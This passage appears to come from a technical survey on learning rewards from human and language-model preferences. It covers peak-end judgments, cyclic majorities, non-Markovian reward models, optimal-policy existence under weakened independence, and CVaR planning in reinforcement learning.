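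The students also rated their discomfort during the trials on a scale from 0 to 14. It was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.65 points on average during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly between the two trials. In a second experiment without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

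Kahneman and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. In an earlier study they describe, people rated a stranger's discomfort from a list of numbers and found 2-5-8-4 much less bad than 2-5-8. The peak-end averages are 6 and 8. Under the same rule, adding a 4 to the episode 2-3 makes it worse, since the average rises from 3 to 4. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't do both, because a final 4 would have to count as good after an 8 and bad after a 3. The only extra memory needed is the worst moment so far.

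Observers show the same pattern, and the people who label an AI system's behavior are also observers. Doctors and nurses who judged patients' overall discomfort during colonoscopies relied on the worst and final moments. Their judgments were unrelated to the length of a procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes from this literature in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*. The correlation between peak-end scores and overall evaluations was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66), and duration had almost no effect. But the average over the whole experience predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and end did. For episodes of equal length, ranking by the average is the same as ranking by the sum. Developers usually compare clips of equal length, so duration neglect is weaker evidence against additive rewards in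 those comparisons than in the cold-water trials. Back (2025) reports that peak and end effects in judgments of well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific.

### Transitive people and cyclic majorities

The peak-end rule gives each episode a number, so its ranking is transitive, but no trajectory utility can represent cyclic preferences. The classic evidence for such preferences is an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. From 18 volunteers, he selected eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices. Each of them chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, and found cycles among these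 preferences.

A majority can be cyclic even if every single judgment comes from a transitive ranking. This is the Condorcet effect, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it. Suppose three people rank three robot runs, $x$, $y$ and $z$:

| Rater | Ranking, best first | $x$ over $y$? | $y$ over $z$? | $z$ over $x$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x, y, z$ | Yes | Yes | No |
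| 2 | $y, z, x$ | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $z, x, y$ | Yes | No | Yes |

Two of the three raters say yes in every column, so the majority prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. One person whose ranking changes from day to day can produce the same percentages. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a professor who always meets her student at the location closest to that day's classroom. Her choices look cyclic over a term, although her ranking by distance is transitive every day.

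Their test for real cycles uses the fact that a transitive ranking can say yes to at most two of the three questions in the table. If $P_{xy}$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$, then any mixture of transitive rankings satisfies

$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} + P_{zx} \le 2.$$

The three raters' sum is exactly 2. If someone chooses $x$ over $y$ 90% of the time, $y$ over $z$ 90% of the time, and $z$ over $x$ 30% of the time, the sum is 2.1. This is above 2, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce these choices. Tversky's majority test would not detect this, because the majority choices still rank $x$ first, $y$ second and $z$ last.

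Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to Tversky's data. Six of his eight participants violated it for some gambles, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The team then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets had significant violations, both from the same student, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce between two and three on average. In simulations, the test detected 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives to the mixture model. It therefore has decent power against large departures, but could miss a slight cycle over a few gambles.

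*Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several later attempts failed to reproduce Tversky's intransitive pattern. However, Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals with majority cycles of a kind predicted by their model, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. The Condorcet effect could also produce such cycles, so they don't prove that anyone held a cyclic preference at any one moment, but a correct prediction of their direction is some evidence for the model.

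*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues with another way to analyze the data. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that people draw a new ranking for each choice. If people instead keep one ranking for a while and then switch, the overall percentages don't show which choices came from the same ranking. The evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences is therefore weaker than one might expect from Tversky's fame, but a developer who pools labels from many raters can get a cycle even if no single rater has one.

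### Cycles in the verdicts of language models

Developers also use language models as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often the verdicts form cycles on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks AI models by comparing their answers to the same instructions. For each instruction, they took three models' answers and had a judge compare every pair in both orders. They averaged the judge's probabilities over the two orders and counted the instructions with intransitive verdicts.

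| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps in quality | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best model clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Top two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that flipped a fair coin for each pair of three answers would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was close to that. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of its verdicts, so it is doubtful that its cycles reflect any preference among the answers.

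Position bias explains some of the cycles with GPT-4-Turbo too. Averaging over both orders reduced them by 17% to 44% compared with choosing one order at random. Some cycles remained even on instructions where no verdict depended on the order. Xu and colleagues attribute these to the judge's shifting criteria, as in rock-paper-scissors. Near-ties are another possible cause, since cycles were most common when all three models were close. A cycle of 51% verdicts and a cycle of 99% verdicts count equally, but their sums in the inequality above are 1.53 and 2.97, and only the second rules out a mixture of transitive rankings.

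When Xu and colleagues averaged each pair's results over all instructions, no three of the 20 models still formed a cycle, but the win rates remained somewhat inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Such small gaps can change a ranking. When Xu and colleagues ranked the models by their win rates against a single opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of the opponent chosen.

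Changing the judge's prompt helped little. A checklist reduced cycles slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) therefore tries to remove inconsistencies from the data used to train judges, by analyzing the verdicts as a graph of wins and losses. Both judges in Xu and colleagues' study date from 2023, so their error rates may not apply to current models.

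### Reward models fitted to history-dependent labels

The standard way to learn a reward from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If $R(\sigma)$ is the sum of the learned rewards over a clip $\sigma$, the probability that a judge picks $\sigma_1$ over $\sigma_2$ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}.$$

In the two-action task, this model learns nothing from a judge who always prefers a mixed pair ($ab$ or $ba$) to a matched one ($aa$ or $bb$). With a Markov reward, $R(ab) + R(ba) = R(aa) + R(bb)$, even if the reward depends on the step number. The four differences in reward between a mixed and a matched pair therefore average zero. If each comparison appears equally often, the best fit sets all four differences to zero and predicts a 50% chance for every comparison, even though the labels contain no errors.

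Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden state $h$ that carries information forward:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

A recurrent neural network learns both $R$ and the update rule $\delta$ from a score $G$ for each trajectory. The method is named after multiple-instance learning, which infers the labels of individual items from labels on groups of them. The agent then receives the hidden state along with the reward, so it can choose actions using the same memory that the reward depends on.

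Early and colleagues tested this on five tasks, such as collecting a key before entering a treasure zone. On the key task, the mean squared error in predicting a trajectory's score was 7.76 for a Markov model and 0.39 for their preferred recurrent model. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the recurrent model did as badly as the Markov model did without noise. But a program generated all the labels from rewards that required memory, so the experiment shows that the method can recover such rewards but doesn't show that people's labels reflect them.

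Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used human labels. Their model replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one, $\sum_t w_t r_t$. The reward $r_t$ may depend on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ on the whole clip, so a single striking moment can dominate. They trained agents on the learned rewards and scored them on the original tasks:

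| Tasks | Original reward | Markov model | Recurrent model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Walking and hopping | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The Preference Transformer did best on average in all three groups, but memory alone doesn't explain the gains. The recurrent model, which also has memory, barely beat the Markov model in the mazes and did worse with the robot arm. Most of the Preference Transformer's lead over the Markov model in walking and hopping comes from one of the four data sets, where it scored 85 and the Markov model scored 12. Kim and colleagues also provided the labels themselves, so the results may not carry over to ordinary raters. Their double backflip experiment is clearer evidence that memory helps. An agent trained with the Preference Transformer learned the move from 300 comparisons,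 while one trained with a Markov reward failed because the reward has to count rotations.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, keep the Markov reward and change the assumption about how people use it. They propose that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Knox and colleagues call this shortfall regret, here in a narrower sense than the cost of learning:

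$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

Suppose one clip shows a car driving from safety toward a wall and ends just before a crash with a reward of −100. Another shows a car coming out of an unavoidable collision with only a scrape, for a reward of −1. The rewards within the clips sum to 0 and −1, so the sum favors the first clip. If the first driver could have avoided all damage and the second did as well as possible, their regrets are 100 and 0, so regret favors the second clip. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip too.

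Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than the sum of rewards did. The regret model also led to policies that matched people's preferences better. The two models agree on complete episodes with the same start and no randomness, so the choice between them matters mainly for short clips. People's labels on these clips can differ from what a sum of rewards would predict, even if the underlying goal is entirely Markov. The regret model assumes that raters can recognize good play, which is less plausible for tasks they don't know well.

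### Additive preferences reported with error

In the two cold-water experiments together, 46 of 69 people chose the trial with more discomfort. Fair coin flips would produce a majority that large only about four times in 1,000. A defender of additive rewards therefore can't easily explain the result by saying that people add up the steps but make random mistakes when they report the total. Random mistakes make a preference less consistent, but they shouldn't make a majority choose the worse option.

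The results of the Preference Transformer are harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues also trained it on labels from a program that added up the task's rewards, and it still did well. So its advantage can come from a reward that is easier to learn from, even if the labels don't depend on history. The competing models lost much of their performance when human labels replaced the program's, which suggests that people weren't just adding up the task's rewards. But people differed from the program partly because they noticed which way the robot was heading. The regret model would predict that too, since a robot heading for the goal has better prospects.

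A better test would use two histories, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that end in the same state, and two continuations, $x$ and $y$. Many raters would compare $h_1x$ with $h_1y$, and $h_2x$ with $h_2y$. The shared history cancels under both an additive reward and the regret model, so raters should prefer the same continuation both times. If 80% of raters choose $x$ after $h_1$ but only 30% do after $h_2$, then neither model fits, however much random error we allow. About 100 labels per comparison would easily reveal a gap of that size, while a gap of five percentage points would take around 800. To separate regret from a plain sum, one could compare clips with equal rewards that end in states with different prospects.

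Even this test can't distinguish a history-dependent preference from a systematic memory error. Kahneman and colleagues consider the choice of the long trial a mistake, and they doubt that the students would have kept their hands in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds. An experimenter could make that offer, or describe both trials side by side before the choice. If people then chose the shorter trial, a reward model trained on their original answers would reproduce a judgment they reject.

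## Optimal policies when no reward function exists

A preference that no reward function can express may still have an optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues determine when it does, using a model they call the direct preference process. The model has finite sets of observations and actions and a fixed number of steps $T$, and the next observation may depend on the whole history. Instead of a reward, it has a preference relation $\preceq$ on probability distributions over complete trajectories.

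Let $D^\pi(h)$ be the distribution over complete trajectories when history $h$ has already happened and the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there. A history is attainable if some policy reaches it with positive probability. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if, for every attainable history $h$ and every policy $\pi'$,

$$D^{\pi'}(h) \preceq D^{\pi}(h).$$

An optimal policy must therefore be best from the start and remain best after anything that can happen, including the agent's own mistakes. In the two-action task, the rule "take the action not yet taken" is optimal, but the fixed plan "$a$, then $b$" is not, because if the agent takes $b$ first by mistake, the plan repeats $b$ and fails.

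### A complete and transitive ranking without an optimal policy

Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' counterexample, an agent acts twice, choosing $a$ or $b$ each time, and sees a fair coin flip after each action. If a distribution over trajectories begins with $a$ and then heads with probability 1, its score is the expected number of times the agent plays $b$. The score of any other distribution is minus that number. Every distribution has a score, so the ranking by score is complete and transitive.

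| Policy | Score from the start | Score after $a$ and heads |
|---|---|---|
| Always play $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| Play $a$, then $b$ after heads or $a$ after tails | −0.5 | 1 |

At the start, heads is not certain, so the best policy never plays $b$. But once the agent has played $a$ and seen heads, playing $b$ is better, so no policy is optimal both at the start and at that later point.

One response is to require only that a policy be best when judged from the start, as "always play $a$" is. Paul Weng studies MDPs in which the designer can rank the rewards but not put numbers on them, and he judges policies by a quantile, such as the median outcome. He proves that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for any given starting state, though the best policy can differ between starting states. The drawback of judging policies only from the start is that the agent may later have to follow a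 plan it no longer considers best.

### A weaker form of independence

Colaço Carr and colleagues instead restrict the preferences. They keep only one direction of the independence axiom, which they call consistency:

$$A \preceq B \;\Longrightarrow\; \alpha A + (1-\alpha)C \preceq \alpha B + (1-\alpha)C \quad \text{for all } C \text{ and } 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Under consistency, mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. In the coin example, the trajectory "$a$, heads, $b$" scores 1 and "$a$, heads, $a$" scores 0, but after each is mixed equally with "$a$, tails, $a$", the scores are −0.5 and 0, so the preference reverses and consistency is violated.

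The existence theorem guarantees a deterministic optimal policy if the ranking of distributions over attainable trajectories is complete, transitive and consistent. Backward induction finds this policy by starting with the histories one step from the end and choosing, for each, an action whose resulting distribution is at least as good as that of any other action. It then moves back one step, keeps the later choices fixed, and repeats. The two-action task can be solved this way without numbers. After $a$, the trajectory $ab$ is preferred to $aa$, so the agent chooses $b$, and after $b$ it chooses $a$. At the first step $ab$ and $ba$ tie, so either action is optimal.

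To prove that these choices are optimal overall, suppose that $\pi$ is already best after every attainable history of length $t+1$, and let $h$ be one of length $t$. Write $\rho(o \mid h,a)$ for the probability of observing $o$ next, and $D^\pi(h \cdot a)$ for the distribution when the agent takes $a$ after $h$ and then follows $\pi$. For any other policy $\pi'$,

$$\begin{aligned} D^{\pi'}(h) &= \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h) \sum_o \rho(o \mid h,a)\, D^{\pi'}(h \cdot (a,o)) \\ &\preceq \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h) \sum_o \rho(o \mid h,a)\, D^{\pi}(h \cdot (a,o)) \\ &= \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h)\, D^{\pi}(h \cdot a) \;\preceq\; D^{\pi}(h). \end{aligned}$$

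The second line replaces each part of the mixture with one that is at least as good. Consistency allows each replacement, one at a time, and transitivity links them. The last step uses the same argument, since $\pi$ chooses the best action at $h$, so no $D^\pi(h \cdot a)$ is better than $D^\pi(h)$. The induction starts at length $T$, where there is nothing left to choose. The proof doesn't use continuity or the other direction of independence.

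The Bellman equation is a special case. If a reward $r(h)$, which may depend on the whole history, expresses the ranking, then comparing two distributions means comparing their expected total rewards. The rewards from before $h$ are the same for every policy and cancel. The requirement that $\pi$ choose a best action after every history then becomes

$$V_\pi(h) = \max_a \Big[\, r(h) + \sum_o \rho(o \mid h,a)\, V_\pi(h \cdot (a,o)) \Big].$$

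The theorem doesn't make planning cheap, because backward induction has to visit every attainable history.

### A second utility that breaks ties

Suppose a designer ranks distributions by the expected value of a utility $u_1$, and uses the expected value of a second utility $u_2$ only to break exact ties. This lexicographic preference satisfies full independence but not continuity, so no expected reward can express it. The existence theorem still applies. The planner keeps two numbers for each history and compares the second numbers only if the first are equal.

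For example, a robot may care first about its chance of delivering a parcel and then about time:

| Route | Chance of delivery | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 10 minutes |
| South | 90% | 6 minutes |
| Shortcut | 89% | 1 minute |

The robot takes the south route. A single reward of 1 for delivery minus 0.001 per minute leads to the same choice, since the south route scores 0.894 and the others score 0.890 and 0.889. But if the shortcut's chance of delivery rises to 89.9%, its score becomes 0.898 and a robot maximizing this reward takes it, although the lexicographic preference still favors the south route. In any finite environment with a fixed horizon, a small enough time penalty gives the right policy, but no single penalty works in all such environments. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

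Even when two options tie exactly on $u_1$, their estimates from data will rarely be equal, so random errors decide the choice and $u_2$ almost never matters. Shakerinava and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that allows some slack in each objective. However, applying slack to each pair of options can create a cycle. Suppose three routes have delivery chances of 90%, 89.4% and 88.8% and take 10, 6 and 1 minutes, and the robot ignores differences of up to one percentage point. The second route then beats the first on time, the third beats the second on time, and the first beats the third on delivery chance. Measuring the slack from the best available delivery chance avoids this cycle.

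### A ban on any chance of a forbidden event

The other example is a ban on some event $E$, such as an accident. Every distribution that gives $E$ any chance ranks below every distribution that gives it none. The designer ranks safe distributions by expected utility and unsafe ones only by their chance of $E$. The formula that Colaço Carr and colleagues print for this has a sign problem. If its constant $\beta$ is positive, riskier distributions score higher, and the proof uses the opposite sign from the definition. A version that works is

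$$\varphi(A) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_A[u] & \text{if } A(E) = 0, \\ m - A(E) & \text{if } A(E) > 0, \end{cases}$$

where $A(E)$ is the probability of $E$ under $A$ and $m$ is the lowest value of $u$. Safe distributions score at least $m$ and unsafe ones score less.

This ranking is consistent. If we mix two safe distributions with the same unsafe one, both mixtures have the same chance of $E$, so they tie. If we mix them with a safe one, their order stays the same, as it does under expected utility. If $A$ is unsafe and $B$ is at least as good, then $B$ has no greater chance of $E$, and this remains true after we mix both with the same $C$. But a strict preference between two safe distributions can become a tie when both are mixed with an unsafe one, so full independence fails. Continuity also fails, as it does whenever there is an outcome that no benefit can offset.

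Suppose a robot must cross a road with a 1% risk of an accident and can then deliver either 5 or 10 parcels with no further risk. With $m = 0$, both plans score −0.01 from the start, but after a safe crossing they score 5 and 10. Backward induction selects the 10-parcel plan, which is also optimal from the start because the two plans tie there. An agent that compared the plans only from the start might choose to deliver 5.

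The safety-first preference of Shakerinava and colleagues is lexicographic, so it would favor 10 parcels even before the crossing. The difference matters more if some risk remains until the end of the episode, because under the ban the agent then minimizes risk and ignores the number of parcels. Few real tasks have a plan with exactly zero risk, so a budget that permits up to 1% risk is more practical. However, mixing can reverse the preferences it implies, so the theorem does not cover it.

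### When limited memory is enough

Real agents cannot store every history. Suppose an agent chooses actions using only the step number and a feature $\phi(h)$ of the history, such as the last few observations. A deterministic policy of this kind can be optimal if and only if, whenever several attainable histories of the same length have the same feature value, at least one action is optimal after all of them. In the two-action task, an agent that records its first action meets this condition, but an agent with no memory does not.

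Colaço Carr and colleagues also state the condition for randomized policies, but there it is not always necessary. Suppose a designer ranks each distribution by the best outcome with a nonzero probability. This ranking is complete, transitive and consistent. In the two-action task, flipping a coin at the second step gives some chance of utility 1 after either first action, so this memoryless policy is optimal at that step even though no single action is optimal after both histories. Full independence excludes such cases because, under it, any chance of taking a worse action makes the policy worse.

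Checking this condition requires knowing the optimal actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues also give two requirements that are easier to check and together guarantee that an optimal policy based on features exists:

- For histories of the same length, the current feature and action determine the probabilities of the next observation. Together with that observation, they also determine the next feature.
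- The ranking depends only on how often each pair of feature and action occurs, with fixed weights for different steps. As a ranking of these frequencies, it is complete, transitive and consistent.

If the ranking of frequencies also satisfies full independence and continuity, the second requirement is equivalent to having a Markov reward on features. The theorem therefore extends the usual result to preferences such as the tie-break. Colaço Carr and colleagues call the first requirement strong.

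*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* points out that a summary of the history must cover available actions as well as preferences. Two histories may lead to the same preferences but leave different actions available, for example if one has used more of a budget. If the state records both, a Bellman recursion over a finite horizon gives a policy that is optimal among all feasible history-dependent policies.

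### Ordinal dynamic programming

Planning with rankings is much older than preference-based reinforcement learning. In 1974, L. G. Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* replaced the numerical objective with preference relations and gave sufficient conditions for backward recursion to find an optimal sequence of decisions. Mitten suggested running the method as a dialogue between a decision maker and a computer. His model requires preferences between partial plans at every state, whereas Colaço Carr and colleagues start from a single ranking of distributions over trajectories, which is closer to how developers collect labels.

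Sobel extended the approach to infinite horizons in 1975 and proved that if an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy is also optimal. *Axioms and Examples Related to Ordinal Dynamic Programming* later generalized several of his results. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (1979), Kreps and Porteus developed a finite-horizon theory for people who care about when uncertainty is resolved. For example, a patient may want a test result today even if it won't affect her treatment.

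Ordinal methods can fail when their conditions don't hold. *Analysis of a Preference Order Assembly Line Problem* examined a published procedure for assigning work on assembly lines and found that it generally violated the required monotonicity condition, so its solutions might not be optimal. For one class of problems where the procedure did work, ordinary dynamic programming could replace it. Henig (1994) argued more broadly that, under common conditions, the principle of optimality holds in shortest-path problems with several attributes if and only if a linear value function represents the preferences. Those conditions must exclude lexicographic preferences, which allow backward recursion but can't be represented by a linear value function. Still, his claim suggests that ordinal methods add less than they seem to if the preferences are continuous.

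*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) also goes beyond sums of rewards. It defines Bellman optimality operators from an order on statistics that the agent updates at each step. This order usually comes from converting the statistics into a real number, and in that case the method does not cover the tie-break or the ban.

### Endless tasks, incomplete rankings and samples

Backward induction needs a last step, and without one an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent can stop at any time and earns $1 - 1/n$ for stopping after $n$ steps. It can always earn more by stopping one step later, but it earns nothing if it never stops, so no policy is optimal.

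Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under lexicographic preferences, a finite MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state if each objective is discounted. But their safety-first model does not discount the chance of a catastrophe, so the theorem doesn't cover that model in endless tasks.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to infinite horizons. They give each two state-action pairs a score for how strongly a person prefers the first to the second. A policy is optimal if its long-run average score against every other policy is at least zero. They prove that some randomized stationary policy is optimal even among history-dependent policies whose long-run averages exist. The proof assumes that, under every deterministic stationary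 policy, the process has a single set of states that it keeps returning to.

A linear program finds such a policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, it has 51 variables and 91 constraints, although there are over a million deterministic stationary policies. But this result doesn't cover all the preferences that the earlier theorem covers. The margins depend only on single steps, and a small change in how often a policy takes each step changes the average only slightly, so the model can't represent the lexicographic tie-break or the ban.

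When preferences are incomplete, there may be no best action. *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* distinguishes a greatest return, which is at least as good as all others, from a maximal return, which no other return beats. Bellman's principle still holds for maximal returns, but finding them takes much more work, since the planner may have to keep many incomparable plans. Suppose step $t$ offers a choice between $2^t$ units of one good and $2^t$ of another, and the designer has no view on how to trade them off. After 20 steps, all $2^{20}$ plans, about a million, are maximal.

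The existence theorem also assumes that the agent knows the environment and the ranking, and it does not bound the number of samples needed to learn them. The 2026 paper proves that an iterative algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ iterations, but each iteration computes exact long-run frequencies and values, so this result does not bound the number of samples either. A PAC guarantee would also need a measure of how far a policy is from optimal, which a ranking alone does not provide.

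Even a numerical score does not help much with the ban, because no finite amount of safe experience proves that a risk is zero. After 300 independent runs without an accident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per run is still about 1%.

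## Risk measures and other objectives that are not expectations

Many goals that violate independence still give every policy a numerical score. A hospital may care more about its worst outcomes than its average one, and a planner may want to spread a benefit evenly. A score that averages a nonlinear function $f$ of each episode's return $G$, $\mathbb{E}[f(G)]$, is an ordinary expected trajectory utility, so it satisfies independence. A score that is a nonlinear function of the whole distribution of returns usually violates it.

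Expected utilities and quantiles are easy to confuse. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan et al., 2025) gives the example of a farmer who fears a poor harvest. She can ask how likely she is to harvest less than 2 tons, or what harvest she can be 90% confident of reaching. That probability is an expected utility, with $f = 1$ for harvests below 2 tons and $f = 0$ for the rest. That amount is a quantile, called the value at risk.

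The quantile violates independence. Suppose wheat always yields 3 tons, while maize yields 2 tons with a 15% chance and 5 tons otherwise. With 90% confidence, the farmer gets at least 3 tons from wheat but only 2 from maize. Now suppose a coin flip gives her 10 tons on heads, whatever she plants, and her crop's yield on tails. Her chance of getting only 2 tons with maize falls to 7.5%, so with 90% confidence she now gets at least 5 tons if she plants maize, compared with 3 if she plants wheat.

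### The mean of the worst outcomes

Value at risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does, because at level $\alpha$ it is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. If an outcome straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

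Suppose a coin flip pays 100 on heads. On tails, the agent chooses between 4 for sure and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent's objective is to maximize CVaR at $\alpha = 1/2$.

| Choice on tails | CVaR from the start | CVaR after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for sure | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble on 0 or 10 | 5 | 0 |

From the start, the worst half of the outcomes is the tails branch, which averages 4 with the sure payment and 5 with the gamble. Once tails has come up, the worst half of the gamble is the 0, so the agent that planned to gamble now wants to take the 4. Both plans give 100 on heads, yet mixing in this shared outcome reverses the preference. CVaR therefore violates even the weak form of independence that guarantees that some policy is optimal after every history.

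The designer can avoid the reversal by applying CVaR again at every step, working backward from the end. After tails the gamble is then worth 0, so the agent takes the 4 and never departs from its plan. But the score now depends on when chance events happen. If a single draw produced 0, 10 or 100 with the same overall probabilities, the gamble would be worth 5 again. Marthe and colleagues (2025) consider such nested measures a poor approximation to the CVaR of the total return. The rest of this discussion concerns the total return, evaluated from the start.

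### Searching over a threshold

Dynamic programming can still find the best plan from the start, because CVaR has a second formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \Big\{\, b - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b - G)^+\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $(b-G)^+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of a threshold $b$, or 0 if it doesn't. Raising $b$ slightly adds the same amount to the first term and subtracts $P(G<b)/\alpha$ times that amount through the second. The expression therefore increases with $b$ until a fraction $\alpha$ of the outcomes lies below $b$, where it equals the mean of those outcomes.

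For a fixed $b$, the expression is an expected utility. In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott used this to split the problem in two. The inner problem adds the accumulated return to the state and minimizes the expected shortfall below $b$ by backward induction. The outer problem searches for the best $b$. The order of the two optimizations doesn't matter because both maximize the same expression.

In the coin example, the expression takes these values:

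| Threshold $b$ | 4 for sure | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 50 | 4 | 5 |

The search selects the gamble and a threshold between 10 and 100. With $b = 10$, the agent still gambles after tails, because it expects a shortfall of 5 from the gamble and 6 from the sure payment. If it chose a new threshold then, it would pick 4 and take the sure payment. Keeping the original threshold therefore commits the agent to its plan.

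The same approach works for quantiles. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) pairs each state with a target level and uses dynamic programming to minimize the probability of ending at or below the target.

The drawback is that the accumulated return can take very many values. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) shows that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and the agent rounds each reward up to a multiple of $\eta$, it loses at most $H\eta/\alpha$ per episode of $H$ steps. With 20 steps and $\alpha = 0.05$, keeping this bound below 0.01 takes about 40,000 levels.

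### A popular shortcut that fails

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the accumulated return. Their method uses a third description of CVaR, as the lowest mean an adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes, if it can multiply each probability by at most $1/\alpha$. In the coin example, the adversary doubles the probability of tails and removes heads. Over several steps, it can reweight one transition at a time, and the weight it gives to the next state determines the risk level there. The algorithm picks the best action for each pair of state and risk level.

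Many later algorithms adopted this idea, and several papers claimed that it finds the optimal policy if the grid of risk levels is fine enough. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved these claims wrong. In their counterexample, $\alpha = 1/2$ and the agent starts in one of two equally likely states. The second state always pays 10. In the first, a safe action pays 0 and a risky action pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 otherwise. The value of each plan depends on the weight that the adversary gives to the first state:

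| Weight on the first state | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |

A policy must choose its action before the adversary picks the worst weight. The safe action therefore has a CVaR of 0 and the risky one −14, so the best attainable CVaR is 0. The algorithm instead lets the agent choose a different action for each weight. The adversary's best weight is then 0.6, and the algorithm returns a value of 4, which no policy achieves. A finer grid doesn't help because the error comes from swapping the maximum and the minimum.

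The decomposition remains valid for evaluating a policy whose actions don't depend on the adversary's weights. A similar decomposition works for optimizing value at risk, because dividing the risk level among the next states is a maximization, and it and the choice of policy can be done in either order. The method of Bäuerle and Ott doesn't have this problem.

Godbout and Durand (2025) show in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that no repair of the shortcut can guarantee a single policy that covers all risk levels. They construct an MDP in which no single policy based on states and risk levels is optimal for every initial risk level, whatever algorithm produces it. They also prove that the algorithm's value can overstate the true CVaR of its own policy but never understate it. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

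### Regret bounds for CVaR

An agent that must learn the environment needs more data for a lower $\alpha$, because fewer episodes fall in the worst $\alpha$ fraction of returns, which determines the CVaR. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and regret is the total CVaR lost over $K$ episodes. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ with $S$ states and $A$ actions. They proved that their own algorithm matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the returns have a sufficiently smooth distribution, but their general bound was of order $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the two rates are about 4.5 and 20 times as large as at $\alpha = 1$.

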